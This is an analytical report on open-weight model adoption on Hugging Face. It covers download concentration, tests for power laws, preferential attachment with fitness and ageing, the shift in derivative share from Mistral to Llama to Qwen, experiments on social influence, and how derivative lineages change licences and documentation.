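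Estimates of each country's share of downloads also vary. According to 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, Hugging Face's spring 2026 report gave Chinese models 41% of downloads, more than twice the 17.1% in Longpre and colleagues' data. The spring report covers a later period and may credit derivatives differently, so the gap does not measure growth. Lambert and Brand (2026) avoid part of the problem by following only about 1,500 mainstream language models. They also find that Chinese models overtook American ones in 2025, so the order of the two countries is more certain than the size of either share.

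Reports can also repeat a download share without the rule used to select the models. Longpre and colleagues collected every model that had ever been among a week's 200 most downloaded. Over 265 weeks, 2,875 models met this rule, and they accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) gives the same percentage as the share of the top 200 models. This is probably the same statistic with the number of models misstated. If so, the error makes the Hub look about fourteen times as concentrated as it was.

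### How to test for a power law

Numbers like these could come from a power law or a wide lognormal distribution, and the two are hard to distinguish with the usual informal check. That check is to plot the number of models above each download count, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. A power law gives a straight line, but a wide lognormal distribution bends so gently that it also looks straight over a hundredfold or thousandfold range, and at the far right there are too few models to reveal the bend.

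Clauset, Shalizi and Newman set out a stricter method in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009), which has become the standard:

1. **Find where the tail begins.** Few real distributions follow a power law all the way down. The method tries many thresholds x<sub>min</sub> and keeps the one above which a power law fits best.
2. **Estimate the exponent.** For the n models above the threshold, a = n / Σ<sub>i</sub> ln(x<sub>i</sub>/x<sub>min</sub>). If three models have 2, 4 and 8 times the threshold, the logarithms add up to 4.16 and a is 0.72. (Clauset and his co-authors quote an exponent that is larger by one, because they describe the share of items at each value rather than above it.)
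3. **Check the fit.** A computer generates many artificial data sets from the fitted power law and measures how far each one strays from its own best fit. If no more than 10% of them stray further than the real data do, the power law is ruled out.
4. **Compare it with other distributions.** The last step asks whether a lognormal, or another heavy-tailed distribution, makes the observed data more probable, and whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

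The fourth step matters because a data set can pass the third and still fit another distribution better. This happened in Tenorio and colleagues' study of wikis, where a power law was often acceptable but never clearly the best fit.

The published figures for the Hub cannot settle the matter. Here are two invented distributions of 2.96 million models. In both, 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 downloads and the top 1.5% have about 99.2% of the total, just as in the summer report:

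| Downloads, at least | Power law (a = 0.71) | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,960,000 | 985,000 |
| 200 | 426,000 | 426,000 |
| 10,000 | 27,000 | 88,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| 100,000,000 | 40 | 190 |

The lognormal has a median between one and two downloads, which is plausible. The power law requires every model to have at least 13 downloads, which is false, so it could describe at most the upper part of the real distribution. Above 200 downloads, the two columns differ by a factor of three to six, so anyone with the full list of counts could easily tell the two distributions apart, even though the headline percentages are identical.

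No one seems to have published a test of this kind on the Hub's downloads. Longpre and colleagues measure concentration with ranked shares and the two indices, which do not require a particular distribution. They have released their data, so other researchers could run the test. They would have to account for automated downloads, which pile up on a few hundred models at the very top, where the method fits the curve. They should also test models of different ages separately, as Wilkinson and Huberman did with Wikipedia articles. With hundreds of thousands of models, the third step will reject almost any simple formula because of tiny deviations, so the comparison in the fourth step would be more informative.

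### Why the shape cannot reveal the cause

Even clear evidence for a power law would not show that downloads lead to more downloads, because automated use could produce the same pattern. Suppose 1,000 programs each load a different default model whenever they start, and a few of the programs have millions of users while most have a handful. The models' downloads would then have the same heavy-tailed distribution as the programs' users, even if nobody had ever looked at a download count. The programs may well have gained users because they were already popular, but the models would have been downloaded only because the programs loaded them.

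A lognormal would not rule out cumulative advantage either, since the "edits beget edits" rule for Wikipedia produces one.

Changes over time are more informative. Google, Meta and OpenAI led in 2021 but lost most of their share within about three years to newcomers who started with no downloads. If past downloads were all that attracted new ones, the early leaders should have kept most of their share. Any advantage they got from popularity was too weak to preserve it when newcomers offered a new kind of model that people wanted.

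## Do the leading models stay ahead?

Among language models, the leading source of new derivatives has changed twice since late 2023. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks the shares month by month. In December 2023, 57% of new derivatives came from the French company Mistral's models. Meta's Llama family then took the lead and peaked at 44% in August 2024, the month after Meta released Llama 3.1. Alibaba's Qwen family rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. By then Llama had fallen to 11%, and all European developers together had 4%.

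Total downloads changed more slowly, because old downloads stay in the total. Qwen did not pass Llama until September 2025, when it had 325.4 million downloads to Llama's 323.7 million. Six months later, Qwen had 942.1 million and Llama had 476.0 million.

### What these figures count

Lambert and Brand track only language models released since ChatGPT. They leave out embedding models and image generators, so their data excludes the small, old models that top the Hub's overall download list. They identify derivatives by the base-model tag and keep only those with more than five lifetime downloads. They also drop copies that repackagers only converted to run on personal computers, so most of the remaining derivatives come from people who did some training.

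The filter didn't remove all the spam. Lambert and Brand attribute a jump in Qwen derivatives in June 2024 mostly to spam, yet they also say Qwen became the leading base model that month, two months before Meta's peak. The release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024, which they also use as a marker, is a safer starting point for Qwen's rise.

Up to July 2025, the download series uses Hugging Face's historical data with abnormal spikes removed. From August 2025, it uses the researchers' own daily records with the spikes left in, so growth after the change looks somewhat faster than it was. Qwen overtook Llama by half a percent just after the change, so the exact month means little, but a two-to-one lead is far too large to be explained by the change in method. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all current measures of adoption "incredibly imprecise".

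### Has anyone overtaken Qwen since?

The release of Qwen3.5 in February 2026 may have contributed to that month's 69%. Lambert and Brand describe the period from May 2025 to March 2026 as an equilibrium in which Qwen had at least 40% of new derivatives and its share grew slowly.

Qwen has led for at least eighteen months, longer than Meta did in 2024 or Mistral before it, and no successor has appeared. Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 4.7 times as many as Llama's. Developers added 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of the year. 凤凰网科技 reports an autumn total of more than 170,000, which is consistent with that pace. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives Alibaba's own figure as over 300,000, about twice Hugging Face's summer count.

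Leads end much sooner on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models running on other companies' servers. Lambert and Brand report usage of its ten most used open models each month, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models process. Meta's share was 37.4% in January 2025, but by August none of its models was in the top ten. DeepSeek's share fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% in January 2026, when Xiaomi had 27.2% with a model released in December. The investor Tunguz describes further reshuffles during 2026 as new models came out.

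The difference in speed makes sense because a developer on OpenRouter can switch models by changing a name in a line of code. Someone who has fine-tuned a model has to train and test again to switch, which is a reason to stay regardless of the base model's popularity.

### Could popularity alone produce this succession?

Suppose 1,000 derivatives exist and ten of them come from one family. Under the simplest form of preferential attachment, the family's expected share stays at 1%, and each new derivative shifts its actual share less than the one before. The standard deviation of its long-run share is only 0.3 percentage points, so the share will almost certainly settle below 2.5%.

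Qwen's share rose from 1% to 69%. There were surely more than 1,000 derivatives by January 2024, which under the simple rule would have made its share even harder to change. So the simple rule is wrong for families of language models. A weaker kind of cumulative advantage is still possible, in which popularity helps but a better or more convenient newcomer can overcome it, or in which popularity wears off.

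### How long attention lasts

Attention to a single model wears off quickly. For *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) collected the public discussions of 1,122,334 models on the Hub from May 2022 to December 2024. Only 8.5% of the models had any comment or proposed change to their files. On average, activity on a model lasted 43 days and involved two people.

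Choksi and colleagues also examined models with at least 100 days of activity. Comments on these models fell steeply for about 50 days and then continued at a low level. The largest communities declined most consistently. Those with more than 100 people generally had a Kendall's τ below −0.3, on a scale where 1 means activity always rises and −1 means it always falls. In ordinary open-source software, by contrast, popular projects tend to last longer.

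The six-week average is probably too low. Developers released about fifteen times as many models in the last three months of the study as in the first three, and a model released in November 2024 could not show more than about six weeks of activity by 10 December. Comments also capture only part of a model's use, because many came from people who could not get a model to run and had no reason to write again once it worked.

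Choksi and colleagues followed models tagged for MLX, Apple's software for running AI on its own chips. Discussion of each model spiked and died out, then spiked again with the next release. The same thing happened among people interested in finance, art and role-playing. The researchers call these communities "nomadic". Their members share an interest or a type of computer, and they turn to whatever model is new.

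Some models are exceptions. Geneformer, a model for analysing gene activity, kept a community in which members contributed technical improvements and the maintainer answered their questions. OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper-large-v2 also kept a community, though one Hugging Face employee wrote 29% of the comments.

### Adding fitness and ageing

In 2001 Ginestra Bianconi and Albert-László Barabási added fitness to preferential attachment. Each node i has a fixed fitness η<sub>i</sub>, and the probability that a new link goes to it becomes

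Π(i) = η<sub>i</sub>k<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> η<sub>j</sub>k<sub>j</sub>,

where k<sub>i</sub> is the number of links it already has. If an old base model has 90 derivatives and a fitness of 1, and a new one has 10 derivatives and a fitness of 9, each is equally likely to get the next derivative.

In this theory, a fitter latecomer can overtake an earlier node, but slowly. The number of links a node has grows as a power of the network's size, with an exponent proportional to the node's fitness. If one node joins when the network has 1,000 members and another, twice as fit, joins at 100,000, the newcomer catches up only when the network reaches 10 million. Mistral, Llama and Qwen replaced one another within about two years, so fitness alone does not explain the speed unless the differences in fitness were very large.

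Ageing can. In *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (2013), Dashun Wang, Chaoming Song and Barabási combined it with fitness to describe how scientific papers gain citations. Their argument, with fine-tunes in place of citations, runs as follows:

1. Let c be the number of fine-tunes a base model has at age t. New ones arrive at the rate dc/dt = λ(c + m)P(t). The c is the rich-get-richer part. The constant m lets a model with no fine-tunes get its first.
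2. P(t) is a lognormal curve that rises after release and then fades, with a total area of one. It represents the interest people take in a model of that age.
3. Dividing by c + m and adding up from the release date gives ln((c + m)/m) = λΦ(z), where z = (ln t − μ)/σ. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ(z) is the share of the model's lifetime interest that has already passed.
4. Solving for c gives c = m(e<sup>λΦ(z)</sup> − 1).

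Immediacy, μ, sets how soon interest arrives. Half of it has arrived by age e<sup>μ</sup>. Longevity, σ, sets how widely that interest is spread over time. Relative fitness, λ, sets how strongly the model attracts fine-tunes compared with its rivals. For a given m, λ alone determines the final number of fine-tunes, m(e<sup>λ</sup> − 1).

Suppose m is 1, λ is 5 and half the interest has passed after six months. The base model has 11 fine-tunes at six months and 147 in the end. Raising its fitness λ by 20%, to 6, raises the final total by about 170%, to 402, because early fine-tunes attract later ones. But growth eventually stops, since P(t) falls towards zero however popular the model has become.

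### The attempt to fit fine-tunes

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, fitted this formula to the total number of fine-tunes each base model had by each month after its release. They set m to 1 because a fine-tune has no reference list. The citation study had used 30 to reflect the typical number of references in a paper. They report that the curve fits most models reasonably well.

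Bhandari and colleagues' parameters for the fifty most fine-tuned base models are less reassuring, because the fit failed for ten of them, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The fitting program returned the same three values, 0.5, 2.0 and 0.5, for all ten. The researchers attribute the failures to irregular growth, but all ten models came out in July 2024 or later, so the program had only a few monthly totals from which to estimate three parameters.

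Another ten have a λ above 30,000, where values around 5 or 10 would be plausible. For OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3, half of all interest would arrive only after about 10<sup>29</sup> months, much longer than the age of the universe. In effect, the program found no ageing in that model and stretched the curve until only its rising part was left. Some less extreme values also give implausible results. With the published parameters for Qwen1.5-0.5B, the formula gives more than six million fine-tunes after a year, about twice the total number of models on the Hub today. Either the table contains an error or the curve fits this model badly.

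The only forecast that can be checked against later data was also wrong. Bhandari and colleagues used 20 days of download data to predict that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. Lambert and Brand report 24.8 million downloads as of May 2026, sixteen months after its release. Different counting rules could explain some of this roughly fiftyfold gap, but are very unlikely to explain all of it.

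Bhandari and colleagues also found that companies' models with moderate fitness started at different speeds and became more alike over a year. They interpret this as consistent with the citation theory, in which head starts fade and fitness decides the outcome. The test is partly circular because they estimated fitness from the same growth curves, and their formula always gives equal totals to models of equal fitness.

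Even a good fit would not have shown that existing fine-tunes attract new ones. If the rate of new fine-tunes depended only on the model's age, the total would be c = NΦ(z), where N is the final number. This formula has no feedback, but it has the same number of parameters and also rises quickly and then levels off. A useful test would fit both formulas to the first half of each model's history and compare how well they predict the second half. Neither formula has a term for the release of a rival, which evidence from OpenRouter suggests often ends a model's run.

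### The old models that never faded

The Hub's most downloaded model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is about five years old. It had 255.4 million downloads in a snapshot from 9 July 2026, or 9.1% of the total for the 3,000 most downloaded models, according to Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. Many others near the top are listed as created in 2022. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻.

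These models have kept their downloads but no longer get much attention. theCUBE Research reports that only one repository was in both the top 25 by downloads and the top 25 by likes in 2026. An ageing curve that fits comments or likes would not describe downloads of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which probably continue because existing software requests the model automatically.

Llama is an intermediate case. According to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, it was still the most downloaded Western family early in 2026, even though Meta no longer updated it. It also kept about 10% of new derivatives, and for each of those a developer had to choose Llama again. *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* (Praas, Balland and Ríos, 2025) reports more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone. That exceeds Lambert and Brand's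 total for every Llama model up to March 2026, so the two sources' download counts are not comparable, but both show heavy use of models from 2024.

### Models, families or organisations?

Whether the leaders stay ahead depends on what counts as a leader, which could be a single model, a family such as Llama, or the organisation behind it. When a developer uploads a safety fix as a new repository, the corrected version starts with no users if the advantage belongs to single models, but should inherit the old version's users if the advantage belongs to the family.

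If cumulative advantage belongs to individual models, a strong first week should lead to a strong first year, whatever the developer does next. Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric helps test this. It divides a model's downloads at a given age by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age, so a score of 1 means the two have equal downloads.

| Model | Score after 7 days | Later score |
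|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 19.2 | 20.3 after 180 days |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 5.9 | 7.4 after 90 days |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 4.2 | 0.8 after 90 days |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 1.6 | 9.6 after 90 days |

GPT-OSS kept its early lead, MiniMax M2.1 lost a good one, and Kimi K2.5 started behind but later moved ahead. These case studies of notable releases show that a model's standing can change after the first week, but they cannot show how often an early lead lasts.

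Model families should pass users on from one version to the next, and Qwen fits this prediction well. Four sizes of Qwen3.5, from 4 billion to 397 billion parameters, scored between 4.2 and 10.4 in their first week, before they had time to build much popularity of their own. Rai describes how a broad family can reinforce itself, as derivatives attract new users who build more derivatives. The daily figures show no sign of this loop gaining strength. The total number of Qwen derivatives grew by about a third in the first seven months of 2026, but the number added each day stayed in the same narrow range.

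Llama is the counterexample. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, when the family was close to its height. Thirteen months later, Lambert and Brand listed the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes. The lists include Llama 2, 3, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but no version of Llama 4. Its release date does not explain the absence, because Qwen3-235B came out in the same month and made the list for its class. Llama's users stayed with the old models or left for another family instead of moving to Llama 4.

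OpenAI was new to this market when it released GPT-OSS. By May 2026, the larger version had 37.8 million downloads, compared with 6.1 million for the next most downloaded model in its size class. OpenAI was already well known outside this market, much as Mike Gravel's campaign was already known outside Digg. Z.ai, Moonshot AI and MiniMax released models near the frontier but remained far behind in total downloads. Meta was also famous, however, and Llama 4 still did poorly.

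These cases suggest that people try a new model at once if it comes from a known family or company, then keep or drop it for other reasons. It is uncertain whether Qwen's name had even that early effect, because Alibaba's models also did well on tests and came in many sizes (the Qwen3 family alone has 66 models). A fairer comparison would match releases from well-known and little-known developers by size and test scores. Meta released new open models in the summer of 2026, according to Rai, and their first months of downloads could show whether Meta's name still attracts users after Llama 4.

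## Does popularity itself cause adoption?

Suppose that 1,000 people start using open-weight models every month. Nine hundred of them own ordinary graphics cards, which can run model A but not model B. The other hundred own larger machines and prefer B. After a month, A has 900 users and B has 100. In the second month, each model gains the same number again, exactly in proportion to the users it already had. This matches the pattern of preferential attachment, even though nobody in the example knows how many users either model has.

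Like hardware, any lasting difference between models can affect both their past popularity and their later adoption. One model may write better code, or its licence may allow commercial use where a rival's does not. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's summer report, attributes Qwen's lead in derivatives to regular releases, a full range of sizes and the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A program may also load a model by default, so its users download a model they never chose. To isolate the effect of popularity, researchers have to change how popular something is, or seems to be, without changing the thing itself.

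### Experiments with songs, projects and votes

In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested this with music. Their website, Music Lab, offered 14,341 visitors 48 songs by little-known bands to listen to, rate and download. In each of two experiments, the site randomly assigned visitors to one of nine groups. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The other eight also saw how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, so the songs' popularity developed separately in each of the eight groups from the same starting point.

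The independent group's downloads measured each song's appeal without social influence. To measure how much luck mattered, the researchers averaged the gaps in a song's market share between pairs of groups. If a song had 2% of downloads in one group, 4% in another and 9% in a third, the gaps would be 2, 5 and 7 percentage points, which average 4.7. If appeal alone decided the outcome, the gaps would be close to zero.

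Showing download counts made the songs' success more unequal and less predictable. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, where the site listed songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid. The song "Lockdown" by the band 52metro ranked 26th of 48 in the independent group, but came first in one of the other groups and 40th in another. Appeal still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

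Salganik and Watts later tested false popularity by reversing the ranking partway through a new run, so that newcomers saw the least downloaded song at the top with the highest count. For most songs the false popularity partly became real, but the very best songs climbed back. People also downloaded fewer songs overall.

Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues tested the idea on working websites in 2014. They gave small donations to randomly chosen new projects on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, and compared them with projects that got nothing. About 70% of the projects given a donation later attracted other donors, compared with 39% of the others. They also gave favourable ratings to product reviews, awards to Wikipedia editors and signatures to online petitions, which raised the chance of further success by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. Larger gifts added little, which does not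 fit simple preferential attachment, where four times the head start should bring four times the later gain.

Popularity can cause adoption, at least for items whose quality is hard to judge, but that doesn't mean small early differences grow without limit.

### Cumulative growth without a popularity signal

Popularity can also help an item when nobody sees a count. In *Cumulative Growth in User-Generated Content Production*, Aaltonen and Seiler (2015) followed 1,310 Wikipedia articles about the Roman Empire, a subject they chose because knowledge of it changes slowly. They removed bot edits, vandalism and edits that only restored an earlier version, which left 62,925 edits.

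Wilkinson and Huberman could not separate the effect of past edits from that of an article's quality or subject. Aaltonen and Seiler compared each article with itself in different weeks, while allowing for the growth of Wikipedia as a whole. They found that the same article gets more edits when it is longer. Fixed differences between subjects, such as the greater interest in Julius Caesar than in an obscure provincial governor, cannot explain this. They estimate that editing would have grown 45% less between 2002 and 2009 if longer articles had not attracted more edits.

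The comparison controls only for factors that stay constant over time. A television series about Rome could bring months of extra editing, making the article longer while interest was still high, and the continued editing could then look like an effect of length. After a series of checks, Aaltonen and Seiler argue that the effect of length is causal. They also find that the additional edits improved the articles, so some of the quality that might seem to be a rival explanation was a product of earlier activity.

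In their account, existing text makes contributing easier, because correcting a sentence takes less work than writing an article. Much the same is true of open-weight models. The more people use a model, the more of them publish quantized copies, write guides and repair the software that runs it, which leaves less work for the next user. This would be real cumulative advantage, and it would continue even if the Hub hid every download count.

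### What carries over to models

The Hub resembles Music Lab in that it offers far more options than anyone could try, shows how many likes and downloads each has, and lets visitors sort by either count. But a song takes only three minutes to try, and it has no benchmark scores or hardware requirements to compare. Someone choosing a model can check benchmarks, run a few of their own tasks and rule out models that will not fit in memory. Companies that run a model for thousands of customers have good reason to do all three.

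Displayed popularity should therefore matter most among models that are nearly interchangeable and that few people have tested, such as dozens of role-playing fine-tunes of the same base model. It should matter least when someone is choosing between a model for a phone and one for a data centre. The guides and software that accumulate around a model should matter more than they do for a song, because a song works equally well whether or not anyone else has downloaded it.

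### Likes and downloads on the Hub

The top-25 lists of most-liked and most-downloaded models for 2026 share only one repository. If attention produced most downloads, the lists should overlap more. According to The AI Wire, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 5,156 likes, or about 300,000 downloads per like over seven months. Qwen3.8-27B had about 400 downloads per like in the autumn listing. The gap is very large, although the comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods.

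Like other observers, theCUBE Research attributes the old models' continued lead to existing software that keeps fetching them. That can explain why they remain on top, but it doesn't explain how they got there. Developers may have built all-MiniLM-L6-v2 into their programs years ago because it was already well known. If so, attention led to its initial adoption, and the software has kept it in use since. Only records from that time could show whether the model's likes rose before or after developers adopted it.

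Below the very top, likes and downloads are more closely related. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a rank correlation of 0.36 between total likes and monthly downloads among 66,909 models, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical order. An attention theory may describe the middle of the Hub better than the very top, which gets most of the downloads.

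### What distinguishes popular models

Wu and colleagues wanted to know what distinguishes popular models from the rest. They started with a crawl of 2.67 million repositories on 28 February 2026 and dropped any that were less than about six months old, were smaller than 300 MiB or had fewer than two likes. The likes requirement removed 93% of the models that passed the other two filters, so even the "unpopular" models in the study had attracted some notice. The researchers then measured 31 features of each repository and compared the top 10% with the bottom 80%, once by downloads and once by likes.

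The length of the model card, the documentation on a model's page, was the best predictor of both downloads and likes. The median card had 451 words for the most downloaded models and 234 for the least downloaded. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, used 26 of the features to distinguish popular models from unpopular ones. Given one of each, it ranked the popular model higher 86% of the time when popularity was measured by downloads and 85% when it was measured by likes.

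No single feature contributed much to this result. Randomly shuffling card lengths among the models lowered the 86% by only 3.5 percentage points. The classifier also missed more than half of the most downloaded models.

These results do not show that a longer model card attracts users. A well-funded laboratory is likely to write better documentation and also to train better models. Popularity could also lead to longer cards, since a developer whose model becomes popular has a reason to expand its page, and the researchers collected the cards and the counts on the same day. The features did not include test scores, follower counts or earlier popularity. Wu and colleagues state that their analysis does not establish causes, so it also cannot show how much a model's popularity increases its later adoption.

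The patterns also varied by type of uploader. When a classifier was trained on one type, such as companies, and tested on another, such as universities, its average score on downloads fell from about 85% to 68%. If longer cards attracted users in the same way everywhere, the patterns should have transferred better.

Models whose metadata named a software library were somewhat more common among the most downloaded models, but the difference was negligible for likes. Quantized copies made up 31.1% of the less-liked models and only 14.7% of the most liked, while the difference was negligible for downloads. Both findings make sense if programs download many files without anyone liking them, and if people who run a quantized copy like the original model instead.

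### Trending lists, bought likes and defaults

The Hub's trending list could send more attention to models that are already getting it, much as Digg's front page did for stories. *Tencent model tops Hugging Face trending list with score of 316* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six of the top ten models on 20 November were marked as new. A list with so many newcomers works against old leaders, though it can enlarge a newcomer's early lead. One of the ten was an adaptation of Qwen3.8-27B, and Apple's third-place entry was built on Wan2.1, so some of the attention goes to derivatives of established models.

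A model has to attract interest before it appears on the list, so its appearance there doesn't show that the list brought it users. A fair comparison would use models ranked just above and just below a page's cutoff, which have nearly the same scores but different visibility. It would need frequent records. According to EconoTimes' *Qwen3.8-27B Reached No. 1 in Hugging Face’s Most-Liked Ranking* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B was among the five most liked models within 48 hours of its release. Any feedback from the display would have ended within hours, so monthly totals would miss it.

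In 2013 Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor reported an experiment in which they gave randomly chosen comments on a social news site a single fake positive vote. Those comments ended up with scores about 25% higher than untouched ones. The evidence for software is weaker. Hao He and colleagues (2024) identified 4.5 million suspected fake stars, the equivalent of likes, on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found that fake stars helped projects attract real ones for less than two months and then became a liability, but the projects that bought stars were not a random sample. Faking downloads on the Hub may be easier than faking likes, since a script can request a file repeatedly but a like requires a registered account.

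Default settings probably influence downloads more than any list does. For years, a programmer who used Hugging Face's Transformers library for sentiment analysis without naming a model got one particular version of DistilBERT, a small language model. Every program written this way added to that model's download count. Similarly, a line of code in vLLM's automated tests, written once, produced a large and lasting download total for OPT-125M.

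Popularity may still affect downloads that come from defaults, because the developer who picked the default may have looked at the download count first. One person's response to popularity would then lead to millions of downloads. The AI Wire reports that coding agents now call the Hub directly, and an agent that searches for a model and takes the most downloaded result would also favour models that are already popular, without any human attention.

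Software releases make the effect of defaults easier to study than that of quality or reputation. When a library replaces its default model, researchers can compare the old and new defaults with similar models over the following weeks. If default status drives downloads, they should shift soon after the release while likes barely change. If users chose the old default for its merits, many will specify it by name and keep using it.

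### Do uploaders who get noticed keep releasing?

The attention model of peer production is about contributors, and an experiment on Wikipedia provides evidence for it. In 2012 Michael Restivo and van de Rijt gave an informal award, a "barnstar", to randomly chosen editors from the most productive 1%. Over the next 90 days the recipients did about 60% more work than similar editors who had received nothing. However, these editors already had a strong habit of contributing, and the theory also has to explain why most newcomers stop after one or two attempts.

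Much of the data for a similar test on the Hub is public. *Economies of Open Intelligence* comes with its download histories, and the Hub lists when each account created its models. Researchers could match hobbyists' first releases by type, size, base model and week, then check whether hobbyists whose releases drew more attention were more likely to publish again within three months. They would have to exclude companies and automated accounts, and include models below the study's threshold of 200 downloads, because a release that nobody wanted is what should make an uploader give up. Deleted repositories are a harder problem, since discouraged uploaders may have removed the releases the test needs.

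Even a careful match would leave differences in skill and ambition. Hugging Face could avoid this problem by featuring randomly chosen first releases on a page for newcomers. If 20% of first-time uploaders normally publish again within three months, detecting a rise to 25% would require about 1,100 uploaders in each group, at the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. Hugging Face could also test the feedback among models by counting the downloads and derivatives that the featured models gained after they left the page.

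## Which models are most built upon, and who repackages them?

A flaw in a base model spreads to the models built on it, and a fix has to spread the same way. The Hub's base-model tags are the best available record of which models were built on which. Laufer and colleagues used them to reconstruct the family trees of the 1.86 million models they collected in 2025. Most of the fine-tunes they found are a generation or two from the start of a tree, but some lineages are nearly 40 generations long.

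### Rebuilding the family trees

The Hub's interface returns at most 1,000 models per list, so the researchers worked through list after list until they had the public data for every model. They then requested the model cards one at a time and obtained 1,247,149. To build the trees, they drew an arrow from each base model to every model whose uploader had named it as a parent. They relied on these entries and did not compare the models' weights.

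Their counts for fine-tunes show how rare the long lineages are:

| Recorded ancestor | Fine-tunes that have one | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 191,072 | 100% |
| Grandparent | 40,922 | 21% |
| Great-grandparent | 10,965 | 6% |

Even the 21% overstates the distance from the developer. Meta lists Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as a fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B, so a hobbyist's fine-tune of the Instruct version is counted as a grandchild, even though it is only one step removed from a model Meta released. But these counts also leave out quantized copies, which often add another step before the model reaches a user.

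The trees are also wide. The researchers counted about 119.8 million pairs of siblings (fine-tunes with the same parent), an average of 1,250 siblings per fine-tune. Two fine-tunes picked at random have a 0.66% chance of sharing a parent, the same as if the fine-tunes were split evenly among 152 base models. The model with the most direct derivatives of all kinds was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs.

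Laufer and colleagues also measured each tree's "structural virality", the average number of links between any two of its members. The average is just under two if 100 derivatives all come directly from one base model, and 34 if the same 101 models form a single chain. Many of the trees had low values, so most of the spread comes from popular base models with many direct derivatives. When a derivative has derivatives of its own, it is usually a fine-tune, because adapters and quantized copies are far less likely to be built upon.

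### What changes down a lineage

The researchers measured how much related models resemble each other by counting the terms in each model's metadata, with more weight given to rare terms. They then compared models by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two models have the same terms in the same proportions and 0 when they have none in common. Models from the same tree were much more alike than random pairs. Two siblings were more alike, on average, than a parent and its fine-tune.

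Two fine-tunes of the same model can resemble each other more than they resemble their parent if they change in the same direction. Suppose a base model lists twenty languages and a restrictive licence, and two people publish fine-tunes that list only English and a permissive licence. The two fine-tunes have the same labels, and both differ from their parent. If each fine-tune changed at random instead, the two would differ from each other by both sets of changes.

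The comparison covers labels and documentation, so it is weak evidence of how the models behave. Many people use the same training software, which fills in the same tags, and two models with identical tags can respond quite differently to a dangerous request.

Licences changed in 15% of the 320,065 parent–child pairs that the researchers compared. They could order the twenty most common licences so that 84% of these changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. The licences for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models mostly come early in the order, and permissive ones such as Apache 2.0 come later. Gemma's licence bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. If an uploader labels a Gemma derivative as Apache 2.0, the next user sees no ban, even though the original terms may still apply.

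Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. The same pattern could arise if uploaders carelessly choose a familiar licence without reading the original one.

Derivatives also come with less documentation. On average, a derivative's model card is about half as long as its parent's, or about 5,000 characters shorter. About 30% of derivatives have cards with wording such as "automatically generated". If a developer adds a warning about a known fault to the base model's card, people who download a derivative may never see it.

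### Counts by family

Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, gives exact totals for Qwen and Google. It compares Meta with Qwen only by ratio, so the last two figures here are approximate:

| Base models from | Derivatives on the Hub |
|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 151,448 |
| Google | 82,506 |
| Meta, all models | about 58,000 |
| Meta, Llama only | about 32,000 |

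The repackager Unsloth was the third-largest source, apparently ahead of Meta. Many of its uploads are copies of Qwen models. A fine-tune built on one of those copies could count towards Unsloth, Qwen or both, so it would be wrong to add the totals.

Alibaba's own August count of Qwen derivatives, more than 300,000, is about twice Hugging Face's. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* compares the two figures and notes that Hugging Face measures activity only on its own site, while Alibaba also runs ModelScope. Derivatives on ModelScope would raise Alibaba's total, though a model on both sites could be counted twice. Alibaba may also include derivatives that lack a base-model tag, or private ones reported by its customers. There seems to be no public breakdown of how much each of these contributes.

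Hugging Face's count is more useful for comparing families because the same rule applies to all of them. It probably underestimates the number of models that could contain a flaw inherited from Qwen.

### The repackagers

*Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that three groups that repackage models received more than 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. The largest, lmstudio-community, uploads copies for the desktop application LM Studio. Comfy prepares files for ComfyUI, a program that generates images and video, and mlx-community converts models for Apple's chips.

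Other repackagers add to this share. Of the ten most downloaded models in the same ranking, only three, all from DeepSeek, were uploaded by the developer that trained them. The other seven were conversions or re-uploads. These included small Llama and Qwen models converted for phones and web browsers, and two recent uploads of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model listed as new in the ranking.

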